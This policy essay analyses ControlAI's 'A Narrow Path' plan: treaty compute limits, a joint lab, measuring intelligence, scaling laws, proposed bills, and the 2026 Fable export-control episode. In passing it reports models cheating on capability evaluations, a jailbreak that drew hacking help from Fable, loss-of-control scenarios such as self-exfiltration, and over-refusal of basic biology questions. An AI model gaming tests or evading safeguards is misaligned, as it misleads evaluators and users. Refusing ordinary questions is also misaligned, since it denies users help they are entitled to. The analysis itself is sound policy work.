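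Research too risky for private companies would move to GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, a joint laboratory loosely modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It would work under the security that governments use for military secrets, and would share results with member countries once it had shown the results to be safe. Miotti expects GUARD's systems to resemble AlphaFold, perhaps extended to most of chemistry and biology. Such a system wouldn't act against its makers, but someone could still use it to design a pathogen, so GUARD might give some results only to member governments.

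Docker asked whether a country like Nigeria could count on receiving these benefits. Miotti's answer was mostly about preventing misuse. That leaves GUARD with a lot of discretion, because the danger that justifies keeping a discovery from the public could also justify keeping it from a less powerful member. A commenter on the forum post by Miotti and colleagues suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions. This might make the industry more willing to accept the plan, but it would also give GUARD, the only laboratory allowed to exceed the limits, a commercial reason to hurry.

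The plan's remaining element is dispute settlement. Miotti spoke of sanctions for countries that break the rules, but if the Commission accused a country of hiding a data centre and the country denied it, somebody would have to decide who was right. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests a similar set of institutions, in which a council makes political decisions, a commission gives scientific advice, an agency monitors compliance and a separate body judges disputes. Having a separate body for disputes is sensible because a country is unlikely to accept a verdict from its accuser.

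### Who could raise the limits

Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their treaty would cap training at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil proposed that the joint laboratory itself update the thresholds.

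These reviews exist mainly to lower the limits as better training methods make the same amount of computation more dangerous. Raising a limit is riskier, because on the plan's premises a limit that is too high could lead to an irreversible disaster, while members who lower one unnecessarily lose some research. The treaty should therefore make limits easy to lower and hard to raise. The joint laboratory shouldn't decide whether to raise a limit, because it would be judging whether its own work may continue. A Narrow Path improves on *Taking control* by keeping the Commission separate from GUARD, so that the Commission could assess GUARD's evidence before members vote.

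AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes chips with a secure processor that blocks computations forbidden by rules several countries have agreed on. The rules are reprogrammable, so one country with the power to update them could raise a limit without a vote. Designers could prevent this by making the chips reject updates that lack digital signatures from several member countries.

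Raising a limit would presumably require evidence that the larger systems are safe, but Phase 1 does not specify how much. The proposals also have different starting points. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which ControlAI's 2025 brief would require a licence.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

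Docker's worry about authoritarian control applies more to Phase 1 than to national laws, because nobody can vote out an international commission or move somewhere it has no power. Miotti pointed out that few people call it tyranny to forbid private nuclear weapons, and argued that international controls have worked before, citing the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning. He also thinks the alternative is worse, since a country that wanted to stop superintelligence without cooperation would have to force other nuclear powers to comply, which could lead to nuclear war. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the Pugwash Conference, where scientists from rival countries met during the Cold War, with influencing several arms treaties.

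This is a good reply to the claim that any worldwide prohibition is tyranny, but a weaker one to the worry about who holds the power. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and owns no weapons, whereas GUARD would own the most powerful AI. Miotti acknowledges that whoever controls such technology will have enormous economic and military power. He presents GUARD as a commitment to share the benefits, but a country can receive medicines from GUARD without having any say in what it builds.

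The record of arms control is also mixed. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Miotti concedes that countries sometimes defect. The world survived these defections, but the plan assumes that a single superintelligence could cause extinction, so its inspectors would need a much better record. Their job would be easier in that monitoring can be built into chips, unlike uranium. But it would be harder in that an AI agent, as Miotti pointed out, can behave like an adversary, whereas a bomb does nothing until someone uses it.

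### A yardstick for intelligence

Phase 2 is meant to replace guesses about AI with a science of intelligence and a metrology of intelligence. The science of intelligence would explain why a system with a given design, training data and amount of computation has the abilities it has. Metrology, the science of measurement, provides units, scales and ways to check instruments against each other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists "metrology for AI risk assessment" among its priorities.

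Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and considers it a physical phenomenon like any other. He says people can already rank a rock, a flower and a mouse by intelligence, but can't tell whether an AI is at the level of a cat or a dog. He thinks researchers should study intelligence the way people studied temperature. They first put one hand in cold water and the other in hot water and noted the difference, then built better instruments, and eventually developed a theory.

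Thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into equal parts. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer made this way agree at both ends, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44, as Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A third thermometer couldn't settle which was right, because its maker would also have had to assume that its liquid expanded evenly. In 1848, about a century after Anders Celsius proposed his scale, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, avoided this problem by defining temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. ControlAI hopes for comparable progress within 20 years, though with far more researchers and computers.

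The comparison with temperature may also fail because intelligence may not have a single scale. A single number works for temperature because two objects that are each in thermal balance with a third are in balance with each other. Nothing similar is known to hold for intelligence. One AI may be better at mathematics and another at persuasion, with no obvious way to weigh one ability against the other. If intelligence has no single scale, regulators will need a separate one for each important ability, and Miotti's limit will have to exclude dangerous combinations of abilities as well as high scores. IQ tests are a warning, since critics argue that test designers have made them more reliable and less biased without learning much more about what they measure.

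Miotti would first measure AIs by comparing them with remote workers, as he also wants the licensing regime to do. He thinks researchers spend too much effort on ever harder exams for AIs, which mostly show how one AI compares with another. A policymaker would rather know whether Claude can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. He also wants people to try to learn something when an AI passes a test they had long regarded as important, such as the Turing test, instead of declaring afterwards that it was never a good test.

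Anka Reuel of Stanford University gives a useful standard for such tests in a talk summarised in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*. An evaluation should be valid, meaning it measures what the claim requires, and reliable, meaning the result isn't mostly noise. She criticises the use of OpenAI's HealthBench to support the claim that GPT-5 can help people make healthcare decisions, because nobody had shown that the benchmark's scores predict what happens to patients. Miotti's comparison would be more valid, since doing the job is the ability in question, but less reliable if it covered only a few tasks and workers.

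### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is the closest thing AI developers have to an engineer's formula. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted an equation to the results. This is the "Chinchilla" law that Miotti mentioned:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

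*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training set grow. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

If a model assigns probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln *p*, so an average error of *L* corresponds to a typical probability of *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>. The table applies the formula to three training runs. One has 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, another does the same amount of calculation with a larger model and less text, and another is the run planned by Tern, the invented company that applied for a training licence.

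| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Predicted error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.858 | 15.6% |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.903 | 14.9% |
| 2 trillion (Tern) | 42 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.780 | 16.9% |

A developer can see from this that the run with a trillion parameters wastes most of its computation, because a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 4.3 trillion tokens would have the same error with about a fifth of the FLOP. Tern can also see before buying any chips that 84 times the computation of the run in the first row would raise the typical probability from 15.6% to 16.9%.

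Even these predictions are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, refitted the equation to data recovered from the original paper's graphs. They found a minimum error of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their version gives Tern's model an error of about 1.86, slightly higher than the original gives the 100-billion-parameter model. The largest models behind the equation had about 16 billion parameters, so Tern would be extrapolating to a model more than 100 times larger. A law derived from a theory would leave less room for this kind of disagreement.

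A bigger problem for a regulator is that the formula doesn't predict any specific ability. It predicts the model's average error over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may concern very little of that text. Suppose 1% of the text is about chemistry, and the model's error on that part falls by 0.5, so that it gives the right token about 1.6 times its earlier probability. This large improvement in chemistry lowers the overall error by only 0.005, far less than the difference between the two versions of the formula.

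Predicting success on whole tasks from small errors is harder. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about once in 170 attempts. At 99% it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Steady progress on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. To predict when that ability will appear, a developer would need to know how the error in the formula translates into mistakes on each step, and no general rule for this exists. Real agents can also notice and correct some of their mistakes, which further complicates the calculation.

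Miotti is therefore right that scaling laws are not enough for his plan. *International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions several things regulators might measure besides computation, including the amount and quality of training data, which *A Narrow Path* apparently considers promising. But adding data to a threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because the Chinchilla law already includes the amount of data and still doesn't predict what a model will be able to do.

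### Two instruments and their limits

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index resembles an early thermometer. Epoch gives each model an ability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and looks for the values that best explain all the known scores together. The expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *s* describes how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. This allows Epoch to compare models that never took the same tests.

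Epoch then fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-4's score of 125.8 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 19% more capable, just as 12°C isn't 20% hotter than 10°C.

The index has supported at least one good forecast. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch put the recent trend at about 15 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives an expected score of about 166 for the best model in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. However, this forecast would have given no indication of how fast scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games would rise in the last six months of that period. Epoch can't calculate expected scores on a new test until some models have taken it, because the test has no difficulty value before then.

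METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to understand. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 61 times as long. Time horizons can be meaningfully compared as ratios, unlike Epoch scores, because zero minutes is a true zero, but this ratio doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 61 times as intelligent.

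In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and is more sensitive to small changes in the statistical method. In March, METR found that correcting one modelling choice reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

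METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive. If five people each attempted 30 tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, METR would have to pay for 24,000 hours of work, or about 12 working years. By the time they finished, models might be able to do even longer tasks, though how much longer is uncertain. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which means growth by a factor of about 17 in a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months, which means a factor of about 8.

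Models can cheat on tests, which makes both instruments less trustworthy. Thermometers don't have this problem. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer to a task without solving it gets a score that is too high. If the evaluators notice and count the attempt as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

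### Forecasting results on unseen tasks

A more ambitious approach is to measure what each task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale describes what a question at a given level requires, starting from 0 for a question that doesn't need that ability or knowledge. The researchers used a language model to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale, and tested 15 AI models on those questions.

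The ratings give each model a profile of scores. If a model's success on reasoning questions falls to 50% at level 4, its reasoning score is 4. The researchers also trained a simple program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Microsoft Research, where some of them work, reported in *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* (2025) that the program's predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The program still predicted better than other methods when the questions came from tasks or benchmarks that were not in its training data.

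These scales are closer to a metrology than either Epoch's index or METR's horizon. Unlike a rank among AIs, a question's level 4 rating doesn't change when better models arrive. The scales can also be used to check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. One benchmark of logical reasoning, based on civil service exams, turned out to require specialist knowledge as well, so a low score on it might not mean poor reasoning.

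But an accuracy of 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, someone who always predicts a correct answer will be right 80% of the time. The questions are also mostly short, while the abilities that worry ControlAI, such as a model copying itself to another computer, involve many steps. And the program needs results from a finished model to predict anything about it, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether Tern should be allowed to start training.

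Forecasts for models that don't exist yet have so far relied on trends. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared how well six methods would have predicted the results of 38 existing models. They then used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons, and that rating to predict its score on tests of agents. They forecast that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at that point, solved about 81%, according to Anthropic.

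A miss of six points over a year is quite good, and flaws in the test may explain part of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole collection, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer might therefore have scored only about 84%, unless they had guessed what the faulty checks required or seen the problems before. The forecast score was probably higher than skill alone could reach, and improving the forecasting method could not have revealed this.

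General Scales predicts how an existing model will perform on new questions, and Pimpale and colleagues predicted how new models would perform on existing problems. Before licensing a larger model, a regulator would want to predict how it would perform on new problems, including ones people think of only after its release. No published method comes close to doing this for dangerous abilities.

### Safe-by-design engineering

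In the other part of Phase 2, developers would use the new science to build AI the way engineers build bridges and nuclear plants, calculating the system's limits from its design. If the calculation showed that the finished system would have a forbidden ability, they would change the design before training it. They would also make sure that any failure causes limited harm.

"Safe by design" therefore applies to a model's abilities as well as to the sandbox it runs in. Suppose a company wants an AI that plans deliveries but can't manipulate people. With today's methods, it could filter manipulative text out of the training data and test the resulting model. With a mature science, it could calculate, as nobody yet can, how much each part of the data, including text about sales, friendship and politics, contributes to the ability to manipulate. It could then choose a mixture that would keep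 that ability below a set level, and measure the finished model to check the calculation.

Writing the requirements is also hard, because they have to cover every situation the system may encounter. Miotti points to formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. He says engineers have used them for some military helicopter and nuclear software. These proofs take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, spent around 20 person-years proving that the core of a small operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, was correct.

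Miotti would start with proofs for the most important components rather than ask for a proof of everything, and he would accept proofs that depend on stated conditions, such as the system having only a certain amount of computing power and no internet access. He also expects AI to make the work cheaper, and mentions AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. Since AlphaProof is a narrow system, the plan would allow it during the 20 years, and progress on proofs wouldn't have to wait for more general AI.

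Proofs about ordinary code will probably arrive well before any science of intelligence. They can show that the software around a model blocks certain actions, as in guaranteed safe AI, but they don't explain what the model has learned. They also depend on knowing what a particular user needs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) moved the first work on applications from last place to second in its programme, so that people who understand those applications could influence the requirements early. This suggests that safe-by-design AI will begin with power grids or factories, where engineers can agree on what counts as a failure, and reach general assistants much later, if at all.

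### What a test for lifting a limit would need

The announcement by Miotti and colleagues calls for a "robust" science and metrology of intelligence, but gives no test for deciding when the science is robust enough to raise a limit. In the interview, Miotti said he wanted the science to predict what a system will and won't be able to do, but he didn't specify how accurate the predictions would have to be or who would check them. This is a serious gap in a plan with a 20-year horizon, because a government tired of waiting could declare the science mature, and an opponent of AI could forever deny that it is.

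The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will suffer damage, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post about a treaty proposal. For 400 reactors, that would mean less than one such accident every 25 years on average. An AI regulator would also have to choose a tolerable risk, and the tolerable risk of extinction would have to be much lower. But a target is useful only if engineers can estimate the risk, so the first requirement for AI is a record of successful predictions.

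In a fair test of prediction, researchers would publish their forecasts before a model is trained. Someone else would then write new tasks, so that neither the forecasters nor the developers could prepare for them. The testers would need to work hard to draw out the model's full abilities, or a forecast of weak performance could look right only because the testing was poor. The forecasts should cover the abilities that worry the regulator, not just an overall score. They should also cover models made with new training methods, since those are most likely to depart from past trends.

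Researchers could start within the existing limits by training models with 10<sup>22</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, forecasting the abilities of a model with just under 10<sup>25</sup>, and then training that model to check the forecast. If such forecasts kept succeeding, GUARD could attempt a slightly larger model in an isolated facility. Each step should be small enough that the model would stay below the danger line even if the forecast were badly wrong. These tests wouldn't show that the theory holds for models far above the limit, so one success shouldn't justify a large increase.

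The record would take time to build. By the same reasoning as for clean safety tests, researchers would need 60 good forecasts in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 will be badly wrong. That would take six years if the world trained ten suitable models a year and researchers made one forecast about each. Several forecasts about the same model wouldn't be fully independent, because a theory that is wrong about the model's hacking may be wrong about its programming for the same reason. Small models are cheap to train and could supply thousands of forecasts, but they provide less evidence about large ones.

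The size of the remaining errors should then determine the safety factor, the margin that Miotti wants between the limit and the danger line. Suppose the regulator decides that an agent able to do 160-hour tasks would be dangerous, and that forecasts of the time horizon are typically wrong by a factor of 2. If it wants room for an error three times as large on a logarithmic scale, it needs a safety factor of 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8, and can permit models with forecast time horizons of up to 20 hours. If better science reduces the typical error to a factor of 1.25, the safety factor falls to about 2 and the limit rises to about 82 hours. The limit therefore rises as forecasts improve, without anyone having to declare the science mature.

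The calculation assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Nuclear weapons show that this assumption can fail even with a good theory. Miotti mentioned tests several orders of magnitude larger than expected, which seems exaggerated, but the American test Castle Bravo in 1954 did reach about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. Its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. A margin based on earlier forecasts wouldn't necessarily cover such a mistake, so the regulator should widen it to allow for unknown mechanisms and lower the limit after any large surprise. Noema's article suggests adding early-warning thresholds below the red lines, at which developers would have to provide stronger evidence before continuing.

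The test also has to establish where the danger line is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to "think backwards" from evidence that would convince policymakers. For biological weapons, that evidence could come from a randomised trial, using harmless substitutes, of whether untrained people do better at the relevant laboratory work with the model's help. There is no equivalent trial for loss of control, because settling the question would mean letting it happen. The regulator would have to set that line using weaker evidence, such as attempts to escape from a simulated network, and allow a larger safety margin.

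Accurate forecasts alone would not be enough to permit a system above the line. A perfect theory might predict that a model will be able to overpower its operators, in which case it should not be built. The treaty therefore needs separate conditions for raising a limit towards the line and for moving past it. The first requires good predictions, and the second also requires a demonstrated way to control the system.

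## What ControlAI asked of legislators and what governments have adopted

In 2025, ControlAI began asking legislators to adopt parts of A Narrow Path. Its Direct Institutional Plan is to write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position. ControlAI designed the campaign so that any citizen could take part independently.

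### How the requests changed

ControlAI's requests became narrower as they came closer to being law. The 2025 brief kept most of the plan's six policies, while the bill ControlAI drafted for the UK in 2026 kept fewer.

| A Narrow Path (2024) | General brief (2025) | UK bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Kept | Kept, but defined by the damage a system could do |
| Ban on systems able to leave their environment | Kept, and extended to some authorised connections | No separate ban, but hacking is a restricted skill |
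| Ban on AI that improves AI | Kept, without the "major role" test | Covers only AI that works with "material autonomy" |
| Ban on systems without a safety justification | Kept, as a safety case | Dropped |
| Licences and a cap on general ability | Three licences | No licences, but the government monitors suppliers of computing power |
| Treaty | Not mentioned | The government must try to negotiate one |

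None of the later texts mentions the 20-year target or GUARD, the joint international laboratory.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments committed to identifying thresholds of unacceptable risk. In the brief, ControlAI offered its four prohibitions as those thresholds, presenting them as something governments had already promised. Governments had agreed only to identify thresholds, not to adopt any of these four, so this framing made the request sound more modest than it was.

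ControlAI adapted its case for the Trump administration in its March 2025 comments on the planned US AI Action Plan. It argued that narrow AI was compatible with the administration's goal of American dominance, but that AGI, which might be only two to four years away, would threaten American security whoever built it. It recast the treaty as a deal in which other countries would accept American standards for reducing risk and pay their share of the cost. This fits awkwardly with A Narrow Path, which was meant to avoid a solution imposed by one country, although other governments could refuse the deal.

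The British bill changed the plan much more. It requires neither a licence nor a safety case, so a developer could start a large training run without anyone's permission. The developer still bears part of the burden of proof, but in a criminal court after the event. If a developer's work has materially improved one of the bill's four precursor skills, such as hacking, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. If the developer also ignored the government's prescribed precautions, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

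The court would also have to consider any further precautions the developer took, but only those designed to prevent superintelligence rather than manage its risks. OpenAI's safety cases for training rely heavily on containing the model, so this part of the bill would give OpenAI little credit for them.

ControlAI improved the rule on automated AI research by replacing "major role" with a much clearer test. The bill bans such research only if the AI determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A researcher could still approve a plan without understanding it. In 2024 Miotti would have let AI design chips, but the bill bans an AI from designing AI chips with material autonomy.

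The power to shut down a model is also more detailed than in the brief. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop if one of the listed skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had broken no law. The order would have to state the evidence for it and would last at most six months. The Home Secretary could renew it only after giving Parliament the reasons. Inspectors could test a model without the company watching and forbid the company to keep the test questions, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass.

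The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting of the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI may have left out licensing because police and courts can enforce a criminal law without a new agency. But the bill omits the main idea of A Narrow Path, that a developer should produce evidence before building a system. It also has no equivalent of Phase 2, so superintelligence would remain illegal regardless of the evidence unless Parliament changed the law.

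The American bill kept the proposal to pause development. ControlAI advised on it, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year, which would help keep it from becoming less effective over time, as a fixed threshold does.

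The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. It could end after a year of quick hiring, even if researchers had learned nothing new about controlling AI. Whether the bill follows A Narrow Path after that depends on what the rules require. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office describes an agency that would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage and supervise the removal of those capabilities. That suggests a developer could create some of them by accident and remove them later.

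### Who signed, and what they signed

ControlAI started its British campaign in November 2024 and has since briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. In the first three months, more than 20 parliamentarians gave their support, over a third of those briefed by then. By 5 May 2026, 125 had done so. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, where they made up about one in fifteen members of the two Houses. Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 125 at the end of July.

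Most of these people did not endorse a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK calls superintelligent AI a danger to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Compulsory incident reporting could count as such regulation, so a lawmaker who wanted nothing more could sign the statement.

A letter of 11 September 2026 is better evidence of support for the ban itself. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and to pursue an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

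The government refused to back the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Sobel introduced the bill as a backbencher, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that such bills very rarely become law. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected it to get little further without government support.

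The government rejected a more limited proposal, Sobel's "kill switch" amendment, which would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. Operators would have to install the equipment to do this and practise using it, and could challenge an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

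ControlAI has begun similar campaigns elsewhere. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* reports that Canadian MPs and senators have signed a statement calling for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and still asks Canada to negotiate. ControlAI's British support is impressive for a small organisation, but it comes from a minority in one parliament, and no government has adopted the ban.

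### Measures that governments have adopted

ControlAI wants developers to get permission in advance and to bear the burden of proof. It also wants a list of banned capabilities and a power to shut systems down. Of the measures adopted so far, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to these proposals.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same figure as in ControlAI's training licence. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It also has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But it can train and release the model without the Commission's approval.

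Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to test these models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU therefore has a version of ControlAI's shutdown power and places some of the burden on the developer, but it lets developers release a model before any official has judged the evidence. The Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not models that can hack computers or copy themselves.

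New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. New York can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but developers don't need the state's approval to train or release a model.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, companies are to police themselves. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine evidence about a model, but the accord has no legal force, so a company could run the model regardless of the auditor's findings.

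Trump had taken a similar approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June. The order directed several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

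Prior access is the part of the order that most resembles ControlAI's plan, but the developer can decline, and the government doesn't have to reach a decision in those 30 days. The test covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous in biology could fall outside it. Its threshold may also be secret, which would make it hard for a developer to know what evidence to prepare. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

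Before the order, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but this doesn't stop the government from using a different law to block a model, as it did ten days after the order. Tech Policy Press therefore went slightly too far in concluding that the final text explicitly forbids the FDA approach.

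### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable is based on a more powerful model, Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to keep users from its most dangerous hacking abilities. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic argued that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

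Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cited a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The evidence behind the decision was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to get information from Fable about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the danger, and that officials had told it about the jailbreak. Anthropic believed the jailbreak unlocked Fable's hacking abilities in only one case and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce similar results.

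Under ControlAI's rule, the jailbreak would have been a good reason to act, because one clear case of forbidden help with hacking is enough to refute a safety justification. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 wouldn't have helped its case, because if the comparison was correct, neither model met the standard. Anthropic also objected that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of leading models. ControlAI would probably agree that its own policy would have that effect.

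Under A Narrow Path, Anthropic would have had to argue that Fable was safe before releasing it, and a regulator would have looked for holes in that argument. Instead, the public had the model for three days before the government acted on a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers. If the researchers had tested another model that week, Fable might have stayed available with the same flaw.

If officials act only on evidence of danger, companies also have a reason to test less and disclose less. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for broad release, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said the company had written the government's legal case for it. ControlAI's rule removes the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer who has done no tests has no safety case to offer.

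The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that block some questions about hacking and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A few days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written of "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. The safeguards are evidence that the Amazon technique no longer works, but they provide very little evidence about techniques nobody has found yet. Some users reported that, with the safeguards in place, the model refused basic questions about biology.

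The lack of stated reasons also left the motive for the June order unclear. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since February over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, so some observers took the order as another punishment. The jailbreak makes a security motive plausible, but outsiders had no official assessment to check. ControlAI's British bill would have required the Home Secretary to set out the evidence in such an order. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

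OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something closer to a pre-release check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026, noted that OpenAI appeared to be limiting the model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the early access a "government-mandated preview". The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI could have refused, and neither describes what the government tested or what result would have blocked the model's public release.

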